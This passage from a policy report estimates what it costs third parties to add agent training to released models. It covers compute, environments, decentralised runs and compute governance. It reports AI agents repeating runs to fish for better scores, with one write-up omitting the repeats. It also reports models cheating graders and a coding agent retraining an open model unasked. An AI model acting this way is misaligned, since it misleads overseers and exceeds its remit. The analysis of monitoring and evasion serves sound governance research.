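A third party that only wants a useful agent needs far less compute than Cursor used to match the best coding agents. Its run would probably be closer to the Together AI and Tmax experiments, which lasted 200 and 500 training steps.

### A worked estimate for computing

Suppose a third party trains a model that uses 32 billion parameters for each token, as Kimi K2.5 does. The run lasts 1,000 steps, with 512 rollouts per step and an average of 50,000 tokens per rollout.

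1. **Tokens.** 1,000 × 512 × 50,000 = 2.56 × 10¹⁰ tokens.
2. **Work per token.** Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP (arithmetic operations) per parameter, and training on it takes about 6. That makes 8 × 32 billion, or 2.56 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token.
3. **Total work.** The two figures multiply to about 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, a small amount next to the thresholds that some laws set in this unit.
4. **Time.** In efficient training, Nvidia's H100 chip manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The run therefore takes about 4,550 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour.

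EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the H100 at $2.95 per hour on November 28. At that rate, the run would cost about $13,400.

That figure is too low, because chips generate text much less efficiently than they train on it. In training, a chip processes many tokens of a finished text at once. In generation, it produces tokens one at a time and spends most of its time fetching parameters and earlier context from memory. Generation accounts for a quarter of the work, or about 1,140 of the GPU-hours. If it runs at a tenth of the training speed, it takes about 11,400 GPU-hours instead.

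Some runs also fail. Together AI tried several set-ups that brought little or no improvement before it found one that worked. The last row below adds the cost of trial and failed runs, assumed to be twice the cost of each successful run.

| Estimate | GPU-hours | Cost at $2.95 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at training speed | 4,550 | $13,400 |
| Generation at a tenth of that speed | 14,800 | $43,600 |
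| With failed and trial runs | 44,400 | $131,000 |

Pretraining a model of this size on, say, 15 trillion tokens would take about 2 million GPU-hours at the same speed. The third party's run, including its failures, takes about 2% of that, which supports the premise that the missing stage needs little compute compared with the original training.

Memory is a barrier as well as total cost. The chips have to hold all of Kimi K2.5's 1.04 trillion parameters, even though only 32 billion are in use at a time. At two bytes each, the parameters alone fill 26 H100s, and updating all of them takes several times more memory, so a hobbyist can't make up for a small budget by running a few chips for a long time. Updating only a small set of added parameters, as Zhai and colleagues did with their search agent, reduces the memory needed.

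### Rental prices

The hourly price of renting an H100 varies more than fourfold between sellers. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) lists rates from $1.49 at the marketplace Vast.ai to $6.98 at Microsoft's Azure. At those rates, the full estimate of 44,400 GPU-hours would cost between $66,000 and $310,000. Customers also pay less than the advertised prices. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a median advertised rate of $3.53 in mid-October, compared with $2.74 for transactions.

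Renting H100 chips became much cheaper between 2023 and 2025, but prices then stopped falling. The index described in *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, fell from $6.62 per H100-hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025, and was $2.80 in March 2026. By then chips were hard to get. On-demand H100s sold out from February to April, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year contract prices rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March. A shortage of on-demand chips most affects customers who need a cluster for only a few weeks, such as a third party training one agent.

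The market may have turned again. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus, but the H100 and H200 prices EconoTimes reported that week were both rising. The H200, which suits long tasks better because it has more memory, was priced at $6.88.

### Comparison with real runs

The estimate is probably still too low, judging by the training of INTELLECT-3, a model that uses 12 billion parameters per token. A step of 4,096 attempts took about 25 minutes, or about 3.1 GPU-minutes per attempt if all 512 chips were working on the step. For a model of that size and attempts of 50,000 tokens, the method above predicts 0.65 GPU-minutes, even with slow generation included. The real run therefore used nearly five times as much GPU time as predicted, and the gap is wider if its attempts were shorter than 50,000 tokens.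 Much of the difference may be time that chips spent waiting for environments or for the slowest attempts to finish.

Multiplying the $43,600 in the table by the same factor gives about $210,000 for one successful run, not counting failed runs. The whole INTELLECT-3 project, including its imitation stages and trial runs, took about 740,000 GPU-hours. That would cost $2.2 million at the November hourly price of an H100 and $5.1 million at the hourly price of the H200s the team used.

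Token prices offer a separate check. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) values compute at what its owner could earn by selling the model's output, which for xAI's Grok 4 was $15 per million tokens. At that price, the tokens in the worked example would cost $384,000. This should be an overestimate, because the price includes xAI's margin and is for a frontier model.

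TBPN Digest's *Prime Intellect launches RL environment hub* (2025) reports from an interview with Will Brown of Prime Intellect that meaningful runs cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, which agrees with the figures above. A start-up with some funding can afford that. The seven-figure budget that OpenAI assumed for an attacker on gpt-oss would pay for several such runs.

### Why long tasks cost more

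Erdil and colleagues estimated that the average transcript was about 20,000 tokens for a task in SWE-bench Verified and about 100,000 for the hardest training tasks of August 2025. They expected half a million within a year. If the attempts in the worked example were that long, the full estimate would rise from $131,000 to at least $1.3 million. The actual cost would probably be higher, because the rule of 8 FLOP per parameter leaves out the work of referring back to earlier tokens when processing each new one.

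Renting more chips shortens a long training run only up to a point, because each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so the steps have to happen in order. If every attempt at a task takes an hour, 1,000 steps take about six weeks, and if every attempt takes a day, they take nearly three years. Trainers can start new attempts before the old ones finish, but the model then learns partly from attempts made by an older version of itself.

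The problem is small for coding sessions like Cursor's, which last minutes. It is worst for work that has to wait for the outside world, such as a negotiation in which the other side takes a day to reply.

Long tasks also make the reward a noisier signal of which actions helped. The noise falls with the square root of the number of attempts averaged, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many attempts.

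### Ord's argument about information

Toby Ord, of the University of Oxford, put a number on how little a model learns from a reward at the end of a long task. In an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord compares how much information each kind of training can supply. In pretraining, every token of text tells the model something about how well it predicted. Ord puts this at up to 16 bits per token at first and about 3 bits once pretraining is well under way. In reinforcement learning on tasks that either succeed or fail, a whole attempt supplies at most

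H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, where p is the model's chance of success. H reaches its maximum of 1 bit when p is 0.5. At a 5% chance of success it is 0.29 bits, and at 1% it is 0.08.

An attempt of 10,000 tokens therefore yields less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per token, and an attempt of a million tokens less than a millionth. In the worked example, 512,000 attempts supply at most 512,000 bits, or 64 kilobytes, while the same number of tokens in late pretraining could supply nearly 10 gigabytes. In a post for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel adds that the usual comparison counts only how few attempts a given amount of computing allows, and leaves out that, for most of training, each attempt also carries much less information than a pretraining sample.

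Ord acknowledges that this is only an upper limit on how much a model could learn. A score for partial success can carry more than one bit. Knowing whether a plan worked may also be far more useful than knowing the exact wording of an online comment.

Experiments with third-party training suggest that rewards can improve a model substantially while providing very little information. Together AI's run had about 100,000 attempts that passed or failed, so the rewards carried at most about 13 kilobytes of information, yet the model's score on SWE-bench Verified nearly doubled. This makes sense if the model already had most of the skills and the rewards mainly taught it when to use them. A model that lacked the skills would need much more information, and reward alone would supply it very slowly. Demonstrations carry information in every token, which helps explain why Qwen3-8B began to learn through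 imitation when reinforcement learning alone had failed.

Ord suspects that the shortage of information limits the range of skills an agent can learn more than how good it can get at any one of them. Google DeepMind's early game-playing agents became superhuman at individual Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. If language-model agents are similar, a third party can build a specialist with few resources but has to spend them again for each new kind of work. The evidence so far is mixed, since the Tmax training carried over to mathematics but Together AI's bug-fixing training did not carry over to terminal tasks.

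### Whether further training pays

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares the gains from more training with the gains from using more computing to answer. In the chart OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, a hundredfold increase in training raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 33% to 66%, while a hundredfold increase in the computing used to answer raised it from about 20% to 80%. From this and similar charts, Ord derives a rule of thumb that ten times as much reinforcement learning brings the same gain as letting the model write three times as many tokens. By this rule, matching a hundredfold increase in tokens would take 10,000 times as much training.

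By this rule, the first round of training is cheap for what it gains, but later rounds soon become expensive. Suppose a third party has spent $131,000 on training and its agent costs $1 per task to run. Ten times as much training would cost another $1.18 million. Tripling the tokens would bring a similar gain for an extra $2 per task, so the extra training saves money only if the agent will do more than about 590,000 tasks. Most third parties would stop early, but a company with as many customers as Cursor has reason to continue.

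Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply from a research group that tracks AI progress, gives reasons to doubt the rule. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the chart's horizontal axis, and Ord read the slopes from a few points. In a separate, smaller-scale study, an improved algorithm gained more than twice as much as GRPO from each increase in computing. Epoch AI also points out that reinforcement learning lets a model complete some long tasks that the earlier model couldn't complete with any number of tokens. For those tasks, the third party has no cheaper alternative to training.

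The same reply estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold per year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when an AI first manages it costs $500 two years later. A developer's restraint may therefore delay an expensive agent much less than it delays a cheap one. The falling cost also means that someone who waits a year may not need to train at all.

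### Building or buying environments

For many third parties, practice tasks would cost more than computing. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment companies and AI laboratories for an Epoch AI newsletter and collected these prices:

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Replica of a website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality replica of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
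| Contract with a supplier | $300,000 to $500,000, often over $1 million per quarter |
| Exclusive use | Four to five times the ordinary price |

If the trainer used each task once, with 64 attempts, the worked example would need 8,000 tasks. Buying them would cost between $1.6 million and $16 million, at least 12 times as much as the compute. Using each task five times would cut the cost to between $320,000 and $3.2 million. Frontier laboratories can also spread the cost across several models. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of replica websites for its ChatGPT agent, and that laboratories reuse such sites for later models.

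For these laboratories, tasks cost little compared with computing. Erdil and colleagues estimate that a laboratory spends $480 on computing each time it trains on a long task, with 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, or $2,400 over five uses. They conclude that spending much less than that on the task itself wastes the computing. Their company, Mechanize, sells such tasks, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but a bad task does waste the computing spent on every attempt at it.

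A third party can avoid most of this expense by making its own tasks. The Tmax team's 13,565 terminal tasks would have cost between $2.7 million and $27 million at the prices Barber and Denain found. The team had Gemini 3 Pro write them instead, although most of the checking programs it wrote needed repair. A company that already sells software can train an agent on its own product. Public code projects supply bug reports with tests, and anyone can take environments from Prime Intellect's hub, which opened in August 2025, or from the hub that supports OpenEnv.

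Free environments are often too easy to teach a frontier model much, but a weaker model can still learn from them. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a model to succeed at a new task at least 2% or 3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the model succeeded about 70% of the time. Tasks that have become too easy for a leading laboratory's model may therefore suit a third party whose model is a year behind.

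Scoring is the harder problem. SemiAnalysis says reinforcement learning on language models works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. Even in coding, tests can confirm that a program works but not that another engineer would want to maintain it. In office work, one of the market's main areas of growth, a grader can compare a spreadsheet with a reference solution or check whether an agent filed an expense report correctly, but judging a legal memo takes written criteria like those behind Ultramarine. Management, negotiation and original research are even harder to score, because experts may disagree about whether an attempt succeeded and the result may take months to appear.

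Interviewees named cheating as their main worry. Models looked up solutions online or found the corrected code in a project's later history. One interviewee said that fixing a grader takes "many many iterations". A third party that skips this work saves money but risks teaching its agent to cheat.

### The skills a project needs

The smallest projects need one competent researcher, and Plaut and Qu each published experiments alone. Training a large model across a cluster takes engineers who can keep hundreds of chips and thousands of containers working together, as Cursor's engineers did. A founder told Barber and Denain that labs behind the frontier tend to prefer imitating recorded successes, which are easy to add to an existing training mix, because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to get working.

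TBPN Digest lists tested training settings among the advantages of frontier laboratories. Outsiders can now find some tested settings in the Tmax, Nebius and Together AI reports, for models of up to 72 billion parameters. A team can also pay Fireworks to run the training loop and supply only the tasks and the grader itself.

For writing good tasks, Barber and Denain's interviewees valued knowledge of the field and long experience with frontier models more than training in machine learning. If it could pay someone else to do the training, an accounting firm might therefore be better placed to build an accounting agent than a group of machine-learning researchers. The interviewees found experts fairly easy to hire but hard to manage, since someone has to check that contractors didn't use a chatbot to solve the tasks.

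### Whether AI agents can do the engineering

In July 2026, OpenAI announced that its GPT-5.6 Sol model had helped train a smaller model, Luna, and saved its researchers several weeks. The Decoder reported that Sol did this on its own from a fairly vague prompt. OpenAI has internal tools and experienced staff that a third party lacks, so independent tests are a better guide to what a third party would need.

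In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished research papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on calls to the model, and credits for renting chips. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the original researchers, acting as reviewers, scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The agents gave up on their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, tested hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, and left more than half of their model budget unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol, working in its own harness on one of the questions, failed in nearly all the same ways.

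*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), published by Epoch AI, describes a narrower task. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one they had not seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how slowly it ran, and Fable 5's brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5's working notes described this as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while Sol's write-up didn't mention the repeats.

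A third party can add agency to a released model without inventing a method. Someone has to install the software, adapt a published recipe and watch the score, and these tasks are much closer to what the agents did well. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, by two members of the Kirgis team, makes a similar distinction between work with a clear measure of success, where agents have made rapid progress, and open-ended research.

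*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested agents on work of the first kind. The agents, also running Claude Opus 4.8, retrained models to reduce faults such as deception and flattery, as measured by public benchmarks. Each trial took about 30 minutes on one H200, or roughly $3.40 at the late-November price. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. An agent might even retrain a model unasked. In September 2026, Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* reported that a coding agent had done this to an open model during a routine maintenance job.

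Agents therefore lower the skill barrier most for a third party that already has a sound grader and a separate test. Without that grader and test, the agent's own report is poor evidence that the training worked. The third party still needs someone who can tell a real gain from a lucky run or a broken grader, and rerunning the final model on fresh tasks adds to the cost.

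## Reinforcement learning over scattered and untrusted computers

The cost estimates so far assume that a third party rents its chips in one place, but it may not need to. Generating attempts takes most of the GPU time in reinforcement learning, and scattered computers can share that work far more easily than they can share pretraining. This matters for any rule that depends on regulators finding large clusters.

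### Why rollouts can run far apart

In pretraining, each chip processes part of a batch of text and calculates how the weights should change. The chips combine their results before starting the next batch. Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for this. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses 60 megabits per second as a typical home upload speed. At that speed, exchanging one update for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, would take about eight days. The model's full training run needed about 235,000 updates, so it would take about 5,000 years.

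Newer methods cut this traffic. With DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for as many as 500 steps before the sites average their changes. But the copies drift apart between averages, which makes training less efficient as the number of sites grows. From its reading of the research, Epoch AI estimates that training at eight sites instead of one is equivalent to losing a third of the compute.

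Rollouts don't depend on one another. A computer that generates them, called a worker, needs only the current weights and a task, and it returns only text and a score. A rollout of 50,000 tokens is roughly 200 kilobytes. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) adds that a worker needs less memory than a training machine because it doesn't calculate updates. A single Apple M3 Ultra with 512 gigabytes of memory can run a model as large as DeepSeek-R1.

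Nearly all the traffic is therefore weights sent to the workers, and those weights can be slightly out of date. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on attempts by versions of itself up to four steps old. The model's reward rose as fast as in ordinary training.

Very few of the weights used to run the model change at each training step. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) traces this to rounding. Training software keeps a precise copy of every weight but rounds it to a shorter number whenever the model runs. A weight of 0.01 has to move by about 0.00004 before the rounded number changes, but a typical step moves it by 0.000003. The rounded number therefore takes about 13 steps in the same direction to change, so about 99% of the rounded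 weights stay the same after any one step.

A trainer can shrink the download by sending only the weights that changed. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this cuts it from 14 gigabytes to 140 megabytes, and the worker still ends up with an exact copy. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calculates a similar hundredfold saving. Cursor similarly sent compressed weight changes to the clusters that ran Composer 2's attempts.

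In *AuroraRL*, Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested a complete system of this kind on Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. The training machines were in one place, and the workers were rented chips in up to four regions of the world. The system came within 9% of the speed they calculated for a single data centre with fast internal links. It produced 21% to 59% more tokens per dollar than a reserved cluster, because chips without those links are cheaper and have no minimum rental of a day or a week.

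These experiments used mathematics problems. Slow connections should matter less for longer tasks, because the bandwidth a worker needs is inversely proportional to the time between updates. Miahi and Belilovsky assumed 50 seconds of work between transfers, while a coding session like Cursor's lasts several minutes.

### How INTELLECT-2 worked

The best-documented run on untrusted computers is INTELLECT-2, which Prime Intellect published in May 2025. The company trained the model on a cluster it trusted and let outsiders generate the rollouts on their own machines. Epoch AI counts more than 800 contributing machines.

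1. The trainer published new weights. A program called SHARDCAST cut the 62-gigabyte file into pieces and passed them through relay servers, so that workers could start downloading before the relays had the whole file. Reaching every worker took 14 minutes on average.
2. The workers made 16 attempts at each of 256 problems. The software assigned the problems by a fixed formula, so a worker couldn't pick easy ones.
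3. Trusted validators checked samples of the work, usually within a minute.
4. The trainer updated the weights with a version of GRPO, which took about 22 minutes. Meanwhile the workers were already generating the next batch with weights at least two steps old.

Step 3 is needed because a contributor who earns credit for rollouts has a reason to cheat, for example by running a smaller model. Prime Intellect checks for this with a method called TOPLOC. While the model generates text, the worker records a compact fingerprint of the model's internal state every 32 tokens. A validator then runs the finished text through the correct model and compares fingerprints. Validation can be up to 100 times faster than generation because it processes all the tokens at once instead of one by one. Other checks look for text that a different model generated and for rollouts that ended suspiciously early.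 Prime Intellect expelled and penalised workers whose files failed.

TOPLOC also detects compressed copies of a model, which limits who can take part. DeepSeek-R1 fits into the Apple computer's 512 gigabytes only when compressed to about six bits per parameter or fewer, so a network that requires full-precision weights would probably reject that computer's work.

The workers did about 4.5 times as much computing as the trainer, partly because the trainer discarded every group of rollouts with identical scores and requested more until it had a full batch. Harder tasks lead to more discarded groups. A released model without agent training would rarely succeed at long tasks, so rollouts would make up an even larger share of the computing for a third party training one. Rollouts are also the part of the work that the third party can distribute across scattered computers.

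### INTELLECT-2's tasks and results

The tasks were short. The model worked on 259,000 mathematics problems and 26,000 programming puzzles, each of which it answered in one go without tools. A correct answer scored 1 and anything else scored 0. The team also wanted users to be able to set how long the model thinks, so each prompt requested a length and the full reward was

reward = task score − 0.0003 × |requested tokens − tokens written|.

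A correct answer that missed the requested length by 1,000 tokens therefore earned 0.7. Requested lengths in the main run ranged from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens.

The starting checkpoint was QwQ-32B, Alibaba's open reasoning model.

| Benchmark | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
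| GPQA Diamond (science) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

INTELLECT-2 gained at most 2.2 points from its training and lost about as much on following instructions, which is weak evidence that the training was worth doing. Kryś and colleagues cite a later evaluation in which it seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B, though they can't tell whether the scattered hardware was the cause. The model also never learned to keep to the requested length.

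Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains to the extensive reinforcement learning QwQ-32B had already undergone. They also found it harder to train stably than another model built on the same pretrained base, and suspect that repeated rounds of reinforcement learning make a model more fragile. If they are right, a model whose developer withheld reinforcement learning would be easier for others to train and have more room to improve.

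Moving from puzzles to agent tasks would raise problems that INTELLECT-2 avoided. Its workers ran the model's code on their own machines in a simple sandbox, and Jaghouar and colleagues say that tasks involving a file system would need stronger isolation. Dishonest workers would also be harder to catch, because TOPLOC confirms only that the right model wrote the text, given what came before it. If a worker forged a tool's output, the model's response to it would still pass. A trainer could prevent this by running the environments on its own servers and having the workers run only the model, much as OpenAI's beta sent tool calls to its customers' servers. The trainer would then have to pay for thousands of containers itself.

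### Runs since INTELLECT-2

In December 2025, Epoch AI still listed INTELLECT-2 as the largest decentralised reinforcement learning run. By then, Prime Intellect had trained a larger model, INTELLECT-3, on multi-turn agent work, but had done so on its own cluster.

The later runs on outsiders' machines appear to be smaller. Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes an open network that pays contributors for rollouts. TAO Daily's *Grail v0 Signals a New Era for Decentralized AI Post Training* reports that the network trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics and matched ordinary training, but TAO Daily is a cryptocurrency news site and the model is tiny. Own Your Mind's *Templar's Exit* reports that Covenant AI, which ran the network, left its underlying blockchain platform in April 2026.

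The most advanced run on scattered hardware, trusted or untrusted, is probably Cursor's Composer 2, a trillion-parameter agent whose attempts ran in several regions on machines that Cursor or its partner controlled. Companies have trained long-task agents on scattered computers they trust, and volunteers have helped train a model on short problems, but nobody appears to have trained a long-task agent on volunteers' computers.

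### Who could stop such a run

Policymakers often confuse distributed training with decentralised training, and Kryś and colleagues want them to separate the two. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates chips at several distant sites. In decentralised training, a community contributes the chips and nobody is in charge. The same technical advances make both possible, but a regulator can order an organisation to stop a distributed run, whereas there would be no way to shut down a truly decentralised one.

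Composer 2 was a distributed run. INTELLECT-2 was only partly decentralized, because outsiders supplied most of the computing but Prime Intellect ran the trainer, the relays, the validators and the software that assigned work. A government could have ended the run by ordering the company to switch off one cluster, but it could not have recovered the model, because every worker held a recent copy of the weights. The method therefore suits open models and is useless to a developer that wants to keep its weights private.

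*Sharing is Caring* (2025), from the company Gensyn, describes a method that comes closer to full decentralisation. Each participant trains their own model and shares its attempts with the others, who can learn from them. There is no central trainer and no common set of weights to send out. Gensyn tested the method on thousands of community members' machines. In mid-2025 Kryś and colleagues judged that no training system was yet fully decentralised, though some start-ups were aiming for this.

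### Forecasts for pretraining over the internet

Epoch AI concludes that pretraining a frontier-scale model over the internet is technically feasible, but that nobody is likely to gather enough chips to do it this decade. Decentralised projects have grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold a year for frontier training. At the end of 2025, their largest pretraining runs still used about a thousandth of the computing that went into xAI's Grok 4. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years.

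To see whether that growth could last, Epoch AI looked at how much computing other networks have attracted. At its peak, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins, could have supplied about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4. Bitcoin's equipment is worth about $30 billion, enough to build a data centre for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. These comparisons suggest that existing training networks could grow between 30-fold and 3,000-fold. The range is wide because Folding@home relied on unpaid volunteers, while Bitcoin pays its participants.

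*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a later and larger pretraining run, which trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens with contributors who could join or leave at any time. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, says there were about 20 contributors, each with eight Nvidia B200 chips, far more computing power than a hobbyist would typically have. He compares the resulting model to a standard one from 2023 or 2024.

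### Rahman's simulation of training below a reporting limit

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Robi Rahman (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) simulates what a well-funded developer could do in about two years if it deliberately kept every site too small to report. Rahman assumes ordinary 100-megabit connections and a limit of 16 H100s' worth of computing per site, taken from a treaty draft by MIRI researchers. The simulation covers pretraining because Rahman considers fine-tuning and reinforcement learning easier to spread out.

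The model discounts the computing in two steps:

useful computing = operations performed × η × χ.

η accounts for the losses from synchronising rarely, compressing the updates and averaging many copies. Averaging usually causes the largest loss. χ accounts for the inefficiency of small sites, which can't hold a large model and so train a small one on far more data than is efficient. With η at 0.37, 34 sites have to perform about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations to reach 10²⁵ FLOP after the η discount. With χ at about 0.63, the resulting model is only as good as one trained with 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a single efficient cluster.

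| Training compute, after the first discount | Sites | Hardware cost | Efficient computing for an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | $30.7 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP (Llama 3.1-405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

Rahman concludes that distributed training could cross every existing or proposed compute threshold and match current frontier models. The table supports the first claim much better than the second. In the last row, $3.8 billion buys a model about as good as one trained efficiently with the amount of compute used for GPT-4.

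The larger figures are also uncertain. The formulas for η come from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, and the simulation applies them to up to 250 times as many copies. Rahman also assumes, in the evader's favour, that good training data is unlimited and that a secret operation can run for two years.

Rahman rates six countermeasures and recommends four of them.

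| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips, with location checks | High | Medium | Yes |
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | High | Low | Yes |
| Registration of clusters with over 1,280 GB of chip memory | Medium | Medium | Yes |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Yes |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | No |
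| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | No |

Capping internet speeds would work against private groups, but would do extreme harm to everyone else. Whistleblowing becomes more effective as an operation grows, because hundreds of sites need many people to install and maintain them. The memory rule closes a gap in proposals that count only a cluster's speed, and would raise the cost of reaching 10²⁵ FLOP by about half. Most of the location checks have yet to be built. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates a software version, which times a chip's replies to trusted servers, as achievable in the near term, and tamper-resistant hardware as needing further research.

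### Why the forecasts understate fine-tuning

For a third party that adds agent training to a released model, scarce computing is a much weaker barrier than these forecasts suggest. The largest active network that Epoch AI found ran at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. The fine-tuning run in the worked example, on a model the size of Kimi K2.5, needed 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which that network could perform in about two hours. Slow generation and idle time might make a real run take 16 times as long, or about a day and a half. A network 300 times smaller than a frontier data centre is therefore large enough, provided that its members' machines can hold the model.

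The countermeasures are somewhat less effective for the same reason. At 16 H100s, the reporting limit in Rahman's simulation, a fine-tuning project of 44,400 GPU-hours would take less than four months. The project would need only one site and a handful of staff, so there would be few potential whistleblowers and few unusual purchases to notice. The memory rule would remain more effective. Kimi K2.5's parameters take up about 2,080 gigabytes at two bytes each, so any single site running the model at that precision would have to register. But every company that serves the model to customers would also have to register, and the register wouldn't show which of them was training it.

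Compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told the news site Transformer that governments could still monitor decentralised training because only about a dozen companies own enough chips for a frontier model. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* adds that cloud companies already collect data on how customers use chips and could share it with governments. The argument about chip ownership concerns frontier pretraining and doesn't apply to a project that costs a few hundred thousand dollars. The cloud companies' data could help governments monitor such a project if it revealed what the chips were doing.

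### Telling rollouts from ordinary use

Software can recognise AI training from outside under good conditions. Ansari reports that classifiers using signals such as power draw, network traffic and memory use identified training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. The classifiers do worse when a customer spreads a job over several cloud companies, and nobody has systematically tested them on customers who try to avoid detection.

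Rollouts pose a different difficulty because a worker only runs a finished set of weights to produce text, often with vLLM, which companies also use to serve customers. Its power draw and memory use should look much like a chatbot server's, even if nobody is trying to hide anything. The 95% figure is for separating training from other work, so it doesn't show whether a classifier could separate rollouts from ordinary use.

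Unlike a machine doing ordinary inference, a rollout worker still receives new weights every few minutes or hours, makes many attempts at the same task, and sends all its output to one place. But companies also run a model many times on one task to test it or to produce data for imitation, so a cloud company would probably have to ask its customer what the work was for.

The trainer is easier to recognise because it calculates updates, but in INTELLECT-2 it did less than a fifth of the computing. A regulator that found the trainer and measured only its chips would underestimate the run's total computing by more than a factor of five. The error would be larger on harder tasks, where more attempts are discarded.

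Cursor's real-time training uses customers' ordinary sessions as rollouts. An inspector who looked only at the machines serving those customers would see a normal commercial product, and would need Cursor's training records to learn that Cursor was also using the sessions to train the model.

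## Whether withholding agent training moves the work to less careful developers

According to the displacement argument, withholding agent training can make things worse. If a developer that tests its models thoroughly releases one without agent training, someone else may add the training, run fewer tests and sell the result. The world then has much the same agent with fewer safeguards. One commenter on *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* predicted that people would build agents even if legislation forbade it, illegally or from countries without such laws.

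Whether restraint backfires depends on two quantities. Let d be the share of the withheld agent work that other developers' agents end up doing, and let k be the harm those agents do per task, relative to the harm the careful developer's agent would have done. Restraint increases total harm if

d × k > 1.

If other developers pick up 80% of the work, withholding increases total harm only if their agents are more than 1.25 times as harmful. If they pick up 30%, the threshold is 3.3 times. The formula suits harms that grow with use, such as deleted files or leaked data. It suits loss of control less well, because a single very capable agent might be enough to cause it, so the ability of the best replacement and the date it arrives matter more than its market share.

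People who make this argument may have one of three outcomes in mind. Other developers may build the same agents at about the same time, in which case d is close to 1 and whether the limit does any good depends on k. They may build them later but more suddenly, which could raise k because nobody has had time to prepare. Or they may build weaker or fewer agents, in which case the limit still does some good.

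### How soon a replacement is available

The leading open-weight developers already release models with agent training. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes that model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, with its largest improvements in work that takes repeated coding, tool use and debugging. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judges that Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that earned Anthropic its revenue. A customer who loses one developer's agent can therefore switch to another's without training anything.

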